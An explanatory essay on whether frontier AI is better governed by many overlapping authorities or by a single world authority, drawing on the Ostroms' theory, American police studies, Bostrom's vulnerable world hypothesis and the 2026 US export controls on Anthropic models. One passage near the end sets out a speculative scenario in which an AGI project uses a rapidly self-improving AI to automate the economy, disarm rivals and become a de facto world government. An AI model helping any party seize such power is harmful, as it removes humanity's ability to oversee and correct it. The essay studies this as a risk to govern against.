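# Polycentric governance of AI as an alternative to a single world authority

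## What is polycentric governance, and what is it an alternative to?

Polycentric governance is governance by many independent authorities with overlapping responsibilities, none of which has final authority over everything. An authority here is any body, public or private, that makes decisions binding or effective for some group without needing another body's permission. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the theory from the 1960s, at first for American cities and later, in Elinor's best-known work, for shared natural resources. For artificial intelligence, it is an alternative to a world government, a binding global agency or any other single procedure that would decide for everyone.

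Several parties have a say in the release of a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer has the first say, because it chooses the safeguards and the release date. In the United States, the federal government also has a say. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The Director of the National Security Agency determines which models are capable enough to be covered. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body, has a consulting role. It also had earlier agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major models before and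 after release (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over the most advanced AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model for testing, require the provider to reduce risks, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. An American state can impose its own duties on developers that do business there. An insurer also has some influence, because some companies will not use a model if the insurer refuses to cover companies that do.

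Several of these powers came into conflict in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the country. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026)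 that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI supply.

So one national government stopped a model everywhere for almost three weeks, without any world authority. It could not have made the model available everywhere, because American permission does not require the Commission to allow a model in Europe or a developer to sell one.

That holds for models that run on servers the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or change the model and nobody can recall it. The asymmetry is reversed for these models. Publication ends the developer's control, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), and a single jurisdiction that allows publication has in effect allowed it for the whole world.

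### Who holds the final power over the rules

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, distinguished monocentric from polycentric systems by who can make, enforce and change legal rules. In a monocentric system, a single office or decision structure holds these powers, backed by "an ultimate monopoly over the legitimate exercise of coercive capabilities". In a polycentric system, many officials and bodies hold limited and fairly independent shares of them, and no one has the final monopoly on force. A system can have many offices and still be monocentric, as when a state has forty ministries but one cabinet can overrule all of them and rewrite their powers.

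Whether the governance of frontier models is already polycentric depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In the world as a whole, no single office can make, enforce and change the rules on releasing a frontier model. Washington cannot amend the EU's AI Act, for example, and Brussels cannot lift an American export control. Inside the United States this is less clear. Trump's order explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Yet within days the executive had imposed a rule on Anthropic and enforced it, and it later withdrew the rule on its own terms. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, one country's governance of frontier models can be fairly monocentric even though the world's is not.

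Ostrom added a second element to the definition, which he took from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In a polycentric order, authorities act independently and change what they do in response to each other, without orders from above. This mutual adjustment takes place within a general system of shared rules, which later writers call overarching rules. The authorities also settle their conflicts within these rules. Ostrom conceded that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected this part of the definition in their first article on the subject.

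The most usable full definition comes from the political scientist Michael McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, who distilled it from decades of work by the Ostroms and their colleagues. It has three parts:

- **Structure.** There are several centres of authority, each independent enough to make collective decisions for some group, and their jurisdictions overlap.
- **Process.** The centres adjust to one another, and in doing so they often set up new formal collaborations or informal commitments.
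- **Outcome.** Out of this comes a regular social order that captures efficiencies of scale at every level and sustains people's capacity to govern themselves.

McGinnis counts two jurisdictions as overlapping if they share people, resources or institutions, so a developer in California and a regulator in Brussels overlap as soon as both make decisions about the same model. In AI policy, parties also adjust to each other. Under the AI Act, a provider can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to one in EU competition law. The June bargain between Anthropic and the Commerce Department was also an adjustment, though Anthropic's product was switched off when it made the deal.

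If the definition of polycentric governance includes good order as an outcome, then "polycentric governance works" is true by definition, and any failure shows only that the system was not polycentric. McGinnis recognizes this problem. He treats the full definition as an ideal that real systems fall short of, and wants the quality of coordination to remain an empirical question. He calls a system "proto-polycentric" if it has the structure and the process but may or may not deliver the outcome. For AI, it makes sense to require the structure and the process, together with some overarching rules, and to leave the outcome open, because whether many authorities produce an acceptable order is the question in dispute.

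### Where the idea comes from

Botanists first used the word "polycentric" for plants with several reproductive cells rather than one, according to *An Introduction to Polycentricity and Governance* (2019). Polanyi brought it into social thought in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). His model was science, where researchers choose their own problems and adjust to each other's results. Their efforts add up because they share an aim, the truth, that no superior could translate into orders. He argued that putting a director in charge would reduce the group's joint power to that of the director. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, trace how he extended the argument to markets, law, art and religion. He did not extend it to government. On Ostrom's reading, Polanyi thought that every society would still depend on some small group with ultimate authority.

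Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) applied the idea of polycentricity to government in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. Reformers thought that American cities, with their overlapping counties, municipalities, special districts and state and federal agencies, had "too many governments and not enough government". They wanted one dominant government for each metropolitan region, an ideal known as Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that different public services may call for different scales of organisation, so having many overlapping units could be reasonable. They did not claim that small units are better than big ones. In a footnote, they added that the concept applies equally to the "regional administration of international affairs".

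### What it is not

Critics soon filed the theory under more familiar headings, and people still confuse it with at least four other things.

Decentralisation is the arrangement most easily mistaken for polycentric governance. A centre that delegates power to local branches can take it back, so the system stays monocentric however many branches it has. McGinnis describes a strict federation whose units all nest neatly under one final authority as fragmented but not fully polycentric. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards, is part of the Commerce Department, so it is not independent of the authority that imposed the export controls. By the same reasoning, a world AI agency with offices on every continent would be decentralised but still monocentric.

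In mere fragmentation, by contrast, the authorities are independent but cannot coordinate to any appreciable degree, and McGinnis excludes that case too. According to Tarko's *Polycentric Governance* (2015), such authorities lack common rules or norms that limit the harm they do to others and stop them from free riding, or enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it. Some features of current AI policy point towards fragmentation. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Foreign regulators can hardly adjust to a framework they cannot read. Conner lists as an open question whether it bars developers from sharing models with other governments.

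The comparison with a market annoyed Ostrom most, because critics used it to dismiss the 1961 article. He replied that a polycentric political system "is not a market". Markets fail to supply public goods, such as clean air over a city, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Competition between suppliers helps only after someone has organised the beneficiaries and made them contribute. The two are easy to confuse because Polanyi counted the market as one of several polycentric orders. But a market in AI models lets buyers choose between products and gives no voice to someone whose bank account a criminal empties with a model's help. *Governing Complexity* (2017) also distinguishes polycentric governance from merely sharing information. The independent centres have to cooperate in building overarching institutions, so an exchange of safety test results between governments would not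 be enough on its own.

Polycentric governance differs from anarchy, though the two can look alike. Ostrom liked to quote Tocqueville, who wrote of the United States in the 1830s that its surface disorder makes a visitor suspect anarchy until he looks deeper. Anarchy also has many centres of decision, but Aligica and Tarko count an anarchic society as polycentric only if it is peaceful, because its rules then function without a single enforcer. This matters for AI because no world police force enforces international rules. On this account, the international system can still be polycentric if its rules work, though it is hard to make rules hold when nobody stands above the parties.

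### One decision for the whole world

The rival idea, a single world authority, also comes in several forms. All of them have one world-level decision procedure, whose decision on a matter settles it for everyone.

A world state would be the most complete form of single world authority, with power to make, enforce and change rules on any subject. A binding agency with a narrow mandate would have much less power. It might license the training of the largest models but have no authority over how a hospital or a school uses them. A global vote would also be monocentric in its effect, even though it has no ruler and billions of people would share the power to decide. The result would bind the minority everywhere, and no other authority would be left that could try the losing option.

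A world federation is also hard to classify. Ostrom regarded the American constitution, with its separated powers and its states, as polycentric, and a world government built on the same plan would presumably qualify too. Yet a law that got past all of its vetoes would still apply to everyone alive, and nobody could move out of its reach. Only having many governments, rather than dividing power within one world government, is an alternative to a single world-level decision procedure.

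Nobody has to choose between purely monocentric and purely polycentric governance. Ostrom wrote that a system that is mainly one can contain elements of the other. He and his co-authors had already accepted in 1961 that collaboration and competition among governments can do harm, and that some central decision-making for the whole area is then needed. How monocentric a real arrangement is depends on how many matters its common procedure covers and how final the resulting decisions are. The EU is somewhere in the middle. The Commission acts for the whole European market on the most advanced AI models, while the member states keep their own armies, police forces and schools. A world arrangement could be similarly mixed, with everyone making a small set of decisions jointly and many separate bodies making the rest. Going further, to a general world authority, would need separate arguments.

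Most serious proposals for governing AI lie between the extremes, so the useful disagreement is about how much has to go into the core. The answer depends on two questions. The first is whether many authorities can together give people collective control over AI, or whether the outcome would merely reflect whichever company or government moved first. The second is which dangers these authorities would fail to prevent, given that one lax jurisdiction can allow the release of a model that nobody can recall.

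## How can many authorities keep order when none stands above them?

Independent authorities keep order mostly by reacting to each other. They adjust to what their neighbours do, make contracts, compete for residents or clients, copy what worked elsewhere, and take disputes to someone both sides accept. None of this needs a superior, but it does need deliberate effort, which is why McGinnis dislikes the phrase "spontaneous order". He argues that a polycentric system has no central planner but is full of officials, organisers and schemers who set up agencies, strike bargains and later renegotiate them.

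### How the mechanisms work

Authorities can adjust to one another without a formal agreement. Elinor Ostrom describes an example from Nashville, Tennessee, in *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform* (1975). The small town of Berry Hill had its own police force, next to the territory of the large Metropolitan Police Department. In 1973 the researchers Rogers and Lipsey surveyed residents of Berry Hill and of Woodbine, an adjacent neighbourhood officially policed by the metropolitan force alone. To their surprise, 15% of Woodbine respondents said Berry Hill's police had sole or joint responsibility for their area. The researchers then rode along with Berry Hill's officers and saw them routinely patrol the adjacent area. The officers also sometimes answered the larger department's calls, because its coverage was thin and all its patrols left the streets for roll call three times a day. A national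 task force, relying on an interview with the metropolitan chief, had earlier reported almost the reverse, that the metropolitan force usually took over the small forces' cases.

Adjustment of this kind rarely makes anyone submit completely to a uniform standard, as McGinnis notes, because each side moves only part of the way. Partial adjustment is enough to fill a gap in patrols, but it works much less well when safety depends on every authority meeting the same standard.

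Small authorities can contract for services that they could not afford to produce. Vincent Ostrom distinguishes providing a service, which means deciding on it and paying for it, from producing it. In an example from Peter Levine's blog post on the police research, a town can provide forensic work for its residents by paying another city's laboratory. Similarly, a small country could pay a foreign institute to test a frontier model and still decide for itself whether to allow the model. However, the buyer is only really independent if it could use another supplier, and there may be few institutes that can test frontier models.

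Competition lets people punish a bad authority by moving to a better one, or by switching to another provider without moving, but only if they are able to leave. Ostrom and Whitaker, in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* (1974), pointed out that dissatisfied white residents of big American cities could move fairly easily, while Black residents could rarely find housing in the suburbs. Competition among authorities for AI companies probably has a similar bias, since a developer can move a project more easily than the people it affects can move their homes. An authority may also serve its own residents at the expense of outsiders. One Illinois village in the same study had long had a reputation as a speed trap, and until shortly before the study, traffic fines had paid for most of its policing.

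Authorities with different rules also give each other evidence. Vincent Ostrom wanted reformers to treat reforms as political experiments, with rival camps stating what they expected to happen. But authorities can learn from such experiments only if they measure the results honestly. Most police records of the time counted workload, such as traffic citations and cleared cases, and Elinor Ostrom warned that pressure inside a department could inflate the figures. AI authorities could mislead each other in a similar way if they judged a policy by the number of incidents developers reported, because the country that most discouraged reporting would look safest.

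People who trade with each other regularly have a reason to set up their own arbitration for the remaining conflicts if it costs less than going to court. Vincent Ostrom, drawing on the economist Gordon Tullock, saw such arrangements in commerce, professional societies and even organised crime. They depend on the parties wanting to keep dealing with each other. Ostrom relied on larger units of government to settle disputes that neither adjustment nor agreement could. This is a problem for anyone applying the theory to the whole world, which has no larger unit above it.

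### When many authorities do well

Vincent Ostrom did not assume that every polycentric system performs well. He named three necessary conditions:

- The units of government match the scale of the effects they govern.
- The units cooperate on joint activities from which all of them gain.
- Other arrangements exist for dealing with conflicts between the units.

Matching the scale means that no single size of government suits every task. A playground affects a few streets, while the air over a city affects the whole region. In AI, a school board can decide whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework, because most of the effects stay in its schools. An open-weight model that helped people build weapons could affect any country, so by Ostrom's test the unit that governs such releases might have to cover the world. That unit would not have to be a world government, because it could cover a large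 area but handle only a narrow set of tasks. Still, anyone who accepts the condition cannot rule out every world-level body in advance.

Larger units also have drawbacks, though. Ostrom wanted the people affected by a service to have representation and a unit's constituents to control it. The two Illinois villages had one trustee for fewer than 1,000 residents, while Chicago had one council member for more than 65,000. A world body would have far more people per representative. Ostrom also objected that subordinates in large hierarchies distort their reports to please their superiors, so those at the top lose information and therefore control. A world AI agency would face this problem with every national office that wanted to look successful.

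The cooperation condition is easier to meet because both sides gain. Two governments that want to know whether a model can find security holes can split the testing and its cost. They need a way to handle conflict when one government's decision cuts off users in the other's country, as the American export controls on Anthropic's models did in June 2026. Whether today's AI bodies meet the three conditions is a separate, empirical question.

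### What the police studies found

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested these ideas on American police forces in the 1970s. Official commissions wanted to merge small forces into large ones, and one recommended eliminating every department with fewer than ten full-time officers. Ostrom found little or no evidence in the commissions' reports that larger departments did better.

Elinor Ostrom's group compared socially and economically similar neighbourhoods that had different kinds of police, such as one in a big city and another in a small independent town nearby. The researchers asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, what the police had done for them and how they rated the service. The first of these studies covered Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and others repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In white, middle-class neighbourhoods, according to Ostrom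 and Whitaker, forces serving fewer than 20,000 people gave better service than forces serving 200,000 to 450,000, at similar or lower cost.

The Chicago comparison is the most striking because the small forces had so little money. It set the Black villages of Phoenix and East Chicago Heights against three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police and relied heavily on part-time officers, who earned $1.60 an hour. Chicago had more than 12,500 officers, gave its cadets 31 weeks of training, and spent over fourteen times as much on each neighbourhood as each village did. The researchers surveyed 213 people in the villages and 294 in the city. The villages did better on three of seven measures of residents' experiences and on four of eight ratings of the service. They did about as well as the city neighbourhoods on the rest.

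The villages needed the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work, and they lost their best officers to neighbouring towns that paid more. The comparison was not randomised, so unmeasured differences may explain part of the result. In the villages, 37% of respondents lived in public housing, compared with none in Chicago. Public housing residents may rate services lower, so this difference probably lowered the villages' ratings.

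In these studies, the researchers found no large centralised department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Elinor Ostrom also reports an analysis of about 2,000 people in 109 cities, in which ratings tended to fall as cities grew, but only weakly. The relationship changed direction at about 20,000 residents in suburbs and 100,000 in central cities, which suggests that people may rate medium-sized departments highest, rather than the smallest. Costs per resident rose with city size, and differences in service quality did not explain the rise.

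The group then studied 80 metropolitan areas and separated different kinds of police work. Areas were more efficient where many independent forces provided patrols and other direct services, and also where only a few producers supplied shared services, such as radio communication and crime laboratories. Two forces rarely duplicated each other's services to the same residents. These results support a mixture of sizes, as the condition about scale would predict. A similar division of labour in AI would have many regulators deciding how people may use models and a few well-equipped laboratories testing the models for all of them.

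Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, conclude from earlier research that community policing, a later attempt to bring the police closer to residents, was generally ineffective in the United States and in many ways unsustainable. They blame the interplay between federal, state and local agencies, which put federal initiatives ahead of community ones, militarised the police and eroded real partnerships with residents.

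Randomised trials of community policing in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda had no more success. They reached about 9 million people, according to *Community Policing Does Not Build Citizen Trust in Police*. EGAP, a research network, reports in *The Effects of Community Policing on Trust in Police and Crime* that the police adopted the practices inconsistently, relations with citizens did not improve and crime did not fall.

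These trials do not refute the earlier comparisons, because they changed how existing police agencies worked, whereas Phoenix and East Chicago Heights had their own forces under local elected officials. Boettke and colleagues' explanation is more worrying for the theory, because it holds that local forces kept their formal independence and still drifted towards the priorities of a more powerful government. If a country gets its AI models and chips from a stronger one, its rules could drift in the same way.

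### The rules that American police could take for granted

All the American police forces in these studies worked under one constitution and one court system, so two towns that disagreed about their powers could take the dispute to court. Vincent Ostrom admitted in 1972 that the 1961 article had neglected overarching rules of this kind, and according to McGinnis, Ostrom's writings never specified them in any detail. Ostrom also warned that predictions do not generally carry over between markets, elections and international relations, because the players face such different strategic choices. The success of small police forces is therefore weak evidence about how states will behave.

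Shared rules have to settle who can take part, give the parties a reason to enforce them, and allow for revision when they stop working. No police force stands above governments to enforce such rules, but Ostrom's account of the American constitution suggests that a system can enforce rules without an enforcer at the top. Congress, the president, the courts and the states hold separate powers and can block each other, and individuals can take officials to court. The arrangement would break down if one group captured every centre of power. Party bosses controlled several American cities and states in the late nineteenth century, but none ever controlled all the centres, so reform remained possible.

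The philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Austin argued that whoever holds ultimate power makes the law and is therefore not bound by it. Ostrom accepted this for a state with a single centre of power, and concluded that moving from many centres to one would mean giving up an enforceable constitution. The same reasoning counts against a world authority with the final word on everything, because nobody outside it could make it obey its own charter.

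Treaties and custom bind states, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between them if both sides accept its jurisdiction. Governments also reward each other for keeping agreements and retaliate when one breaks them. Firms can settle cross-border disputes by arbitration, partly because courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards under a 1958 convention.

Two parts of the American arrangement are mostly missing, though. One is the power to block. The European Commission can restrict a model in Europe, but it cannot veto the model's release elsewhere. The other is access for individuals, since a person harmed by an AI system from abroad usually has no court above both countries to turn to. Revising the rules is also hard, because a state can generally refuse a treaty change it dislikes.

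States therefore have a patchwork in place of overarching rules, and it depends heavily on each state's interest in future dealings. That interest is strong in matters such as product standards and market access, where governments deal with each other constantly and can compensate each other for losses. It is weaker when a single decision can do irreversible harm. Climate change, on which Elinor Ostrom favoured action at many levels, at least leaves decades for adjustment. The release of a dangerous open-weight model might leave no time to adjust, and no later agreement could recall the model.

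### Six ways in which such systems fail

McGinnis expects real polycentric systems to fall short in six typical ways. His examples come mainly from American health care and pollution, but a counterpart to each failure is easy to find in AI policy.

| Typical failure | What it could look like in AI | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Unequal capacity to organise:** small, concentrated groups act together more easily than large, scattered ones. | A few frontier developers agree on a lobbying position long before millions of affected workers do. | Keep other channels open to groups that the existing ones shut out, and lower their costs of organising. |
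| **Bias to small changes:** many parties can block a large one. | Legislators shorten a reporting deadline but cannot agree on who may release a model. | Appeal to an authority at another level to break the deadlock. |
| **Complexity:** outsiders get lost and experts gain an advantage. | A patient cannot find out which of five bodies is responsible for a faulty diagnostic model. | Create new connections that give people other ways to take part. |
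| **Splits between sectors:** a network of insiders runs each policy field. | Export-control officials and health regulators make rules for the same model without talking to each other. | New technologies and shocks can change the links between fields. |
| **Failed coordination:** joint action gets harder as more parties have to agree. | Three countries test a model for cyber risks and none tests it for biological ones. | A visible gap can prompt others to act from below, or leaders to act from above. |
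| **Unclear purpose:** the authorities have no single goal in common. | One government regulates to prevent disasters, another to win a technological race. | Remember that several goals can be legitimate at once. |

McGinnis warns that well-organised groups may use the coercive power of public authorities to exploit groups that cannot defend themselves, by shifting burdens onto them. He therefore thinks one of the main tasks of authorities should be to make organising easier. For AI, that might mean paying for independent experts who work for patients, workers or small countries.

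A partial success can also make a larger reform harder. Many early supporters of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, hoped it would grow to cover everyone. Instead, its unexpectedly high costs led to strong opposition to expanding it, and people who already had good coverage were reluctant to risk it for a broader programme. A voluntary testing scheme for AI models could have a similar effect if it satisfied the companies and officials involved and left them little reason to accept a binding one.

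Some of the remedies look weak for AI. Recognising that several goals are legitimate may calm a dispute, but it does not settle what authorities should do when safety conflicts with speed. Waiting for a shock to connect separate policy fields is a poor plan when the shock could be the disaster the rules should prevent. The remedies for deadlock and failed coordination, which McGinnis calls the Achilles' heel of polycentric governance, rely partly on help from a higher level. An American town can turn to its state, and a state to the federal government, but governments that disagree about AI have no higher government to turn to, though they can turn to cities, companies or other governments.

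McGinnis's success story about pollution also depends on a higher authority. American producers once polluted with little or no consequence. Some states then imposed strict rules, and poorer states offered laxer ones to attract industry, until national regulations set a floor. Meanwhile, campaigners named and shamed polluters, consumers noticed, and companies began competing to be greener. Campaigners, consumers and companies could put similar pressure on AI developers across borders without a world government. The floor would be harder to reproduce, because it came from a national government that could bind every state.

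## Would one world authority over AI do better than many?

One world authority over AI would do better than many if some dangers had to be reliably prevented in every country, and if people could trust the authority and correct it when it went wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the fullest argument that such dangers may exist. Critics of world government, from Immanuel Kant to John Rawls, mostly doubt that anyone could correct such an authority. Past attempts to govern trade, the ozone layer, the climate, the internet and nuclear weapons offer some evidence for both sides, though none of these problems developed as fast as AI.

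### The case for one authority

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. The main attraction is that a singleton could end arms races or stop one state from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else.

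The concept of a singleton is broader than that of a world government. Bostrom would even count a universally shared moral code, as long as people enforced it on each other and it coordinated their actions. No office would have final authority in such a world, so it would look much like a polycentric order with very strong overarching rules. An argument for a singleton is therefore not by itself an argument for a world agency.

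Bostrom made a more urgent argument later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal in the world. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

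Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

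The case for a world-level authority then has four premises:

1. Technology may at some point let a few actors, or many actors following ordinary incentives, devastate civilisation.
2. Limited measures such as secrecy, control of materials and deterrence cannot stop all of them.
3. Only prevention that works in every country can, and some states will not supply it on their own.
4. The capacity for prevention has to exist before the danger becomes obvious.

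Nobody has shown that such a technology is coming. Bostrom treats this as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that his hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. A defender can reply that the stakes are so high that the argument needs only a fair probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom says that the hypothesis supports global governance roughly in proportion to its probability. But by the same reasoning, the risk of a permanent world tyranny also deserves weight, even if it is unlikely.

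The claim that limited measures would fail depends on how many people no threat could deter. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million fits this description, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. One objection is that frontier AI looks more like the real atomic bomb than the imaginary one, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) counts these chips among the hardest goods to produce that people have ever designed.

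That scarcity does not help against a dangerous open-weight model, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Narrow controls also tend to expand. As Ball recounts, American officials first restricted China's access to a small range of chips in 2022. A little over two years later, they had written rules for large data centres and advanced models around the world, although the next administration dropped that framework in 2025.

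Even if every government could perfectly police its own territory, some might choose not to. Bostrom gives the example of a biological discovery that would let one malicious person start a pandemic that kills billions. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. States would also have a reason to attack each other if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. Bostrom names AI as one technology that might create such a situation.

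The best objection is that global capacity need not come from a world government, and Bostrom agrees. His argument supports only institutions that can reliably solve coordination problems where failure would mean devastation. They need not make states cooperate on anything else. States could set them up by treaty, or a dominant superpower could impose a solution in an emergency. Reliability is the difficulty, because a treaty that a great power can leave does not stop that power from doing what it is determined to do. A body that could stop the United States or China from training a model would need more force than either of them, however few its tasks.

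Bostrom assumes that negotiations can take decades, while a danger might have to be stopped within days of being noticed, or even sooner. He therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby. In its most intense form, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would pass suspicious scenes to human officers. This version would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

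Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He proposes designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before it operates, which makes the safest version of his central system partly polycentric. A separate problem is how quickly these parties could agree in an AI emergency.

Bostrom sets most of the drawbacks aside and offers no overall judgement on whether the world should build any of this. His argument gives a real reason to want a worldwide capacity to guard against a few extreme dangers, but hardly any reason to want a world authority over how schools or hospitals use AI.

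### The case against it

People could not escape a bad world government. When a single state fails, people can emigrate, rivals can overtake it, other states can intervene, and reformers can point to better societies abroad. Bostrom lists these protections and grants that none would work in a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* names three dangers, from the most likely to the most serious: less diversity and competition, no possibility of emigration, and global despotism.

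Kant made the classic version of this objection in 1795. He preferred separate states to merging them under one power, because he thought laws lose their force as a government's range expands and "a soulless despotism" finally decays into anarchy. Two centuries later, Rawls followed him in expecting a world government to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil strife, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. But the encyclopedia also describes a world republic of free and equal individuals as Kant's ultimate political ideal.

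Scholars disagree about how far Kant's objection reaches. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only the violent creation of a world state, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) argues that Kant also feared a world state that already existed, for two reasons. People would find its affairs so remote from their lives that they would lose interest in the public debate that restrains rulers. Its rulers would also face no foreign rivals, so they would have less reason to allow the freedom that strengthens an economy and lets citizens educate themselves politically. Advanced AI could make the second problem worse, because a government that could automate its economy and army would depend even less on free citizens.

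Defenders of a world AI agency can answer that Kant and Rawls were discussing a state with general powers. If an agency only licensed the largest training runs, people could still move between countries with very different laws. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed giving world bodies the last word on some subjects and states the last word on others. Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable, adds that it would not need a single leader or the abolition of national armies. Limiting an agency's powers is a good answer for most subjects but a weaker one for AI, because even an agency with a narrow mandate to decide which capable models may exist would have some power over every industry, army and newspaper that uses them.

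Capture is another danger. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected a world government to pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of states. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point to undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and note that a single institution can make lobbying cheaper. Ball similarly argues that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens could all press a central American regulator to slow AI down. A world regulator would presumably attract such groups from every country.

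Dividing authority does not remove the danger of capture. Cihon and colleagues observe that powerful parties can afford to send representatives to every forum, while smaller ones cannot. But if one of several regulators starts approving every model, test results from the other regulators may expose it. That check would be missing if a single world regulator were captured.

A world regulator's honest mistakes could also go unnoticed, because there would be no other regulator to compare it with. Supporters of international AI projects have suggested expiry dates as a safeguard. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, recommends a temporary arrangement with a binding duty to renegotiate it after some years, as governments once did with the satellite organisation Intelsat.

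An expiry date for a world authority works only if somebody can enforce it. Intelsat could not have defied the governments that created it, but a singleton in Bostrom's sense can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including its own expiry. Many authorities can also make permanent mistakes, such as allowing human extinction. Both arrangements could therefore lead to irreversible loss, and nobody has reliable probabilities for either.

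The last objection is political. Ball wrote in 2025 that advanced AI might eventually need global governance but that "there is currently no path to achieving it". The United States and China compete over technology and its standards, and international institutions are weakening. Ball also sees a conflict with sovereignty, since he doubts that anyone could enforce even the outer limits on AI use without worldwide surveillance.

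Forethought describes how a single world authority could arise without worldwide agreement. Suppose the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can, is able to control it. If the AI quickly improved itself far beyond human ability, the project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is. Other countries might also prevent it by threatening war or withholding parts that the chip industry needs.

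A world authority could arise, but whoever won the AI race would control it. Forethought thinks global democratic control is unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up so much power. It prefers a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes. So the single authority most likely to arise in the near future would exclude most of humanity from its decisions.

### What earlier institutions achieved

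Cihon and colleagues used the history of international institutions to compare central and divided governance of AI, and identified six considerations. Political power and efficient participation favour a central body. Slowness and brittleness count against it, as does the trade-off between having many members and having strict rules. Forum shopping and policy coordination can point either way.

History provides poor evidence here because the institutions differed in much more than structure. The World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank all had strong American support. Cihon and colleagues note that these institutions' influence may simply have reflected American power.

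The WTO is still the best example of the political power a central body can have. Its basic rule, that a member must treat all other members equally, became the foundation of world trade. Negotiators of environmental treaties even avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. A strong AI body might likewise discourage labour or health agreements involving AI, so this influence over other fields is not purely an advantage.

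The WTO's dependence on its strongest member later became a weakness. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few to hear cases. A country that loses a dispute can still appeal, but no one can hear the case. Some members created their own appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only those that joined.

Central bodies have a clearer advantage in cost. Governments pay for travel, reports and secretariats many times over because there are hundreds of environmental agreements, some of them overlapping. Poorer countries and campaign groups suffer most, and they face the same problem with AI meetings scattered around the world. Separate AI bodies also compete for the same few technical experts. A single forum would at least let more people attend, although attending is very different from sharing in the decisions.

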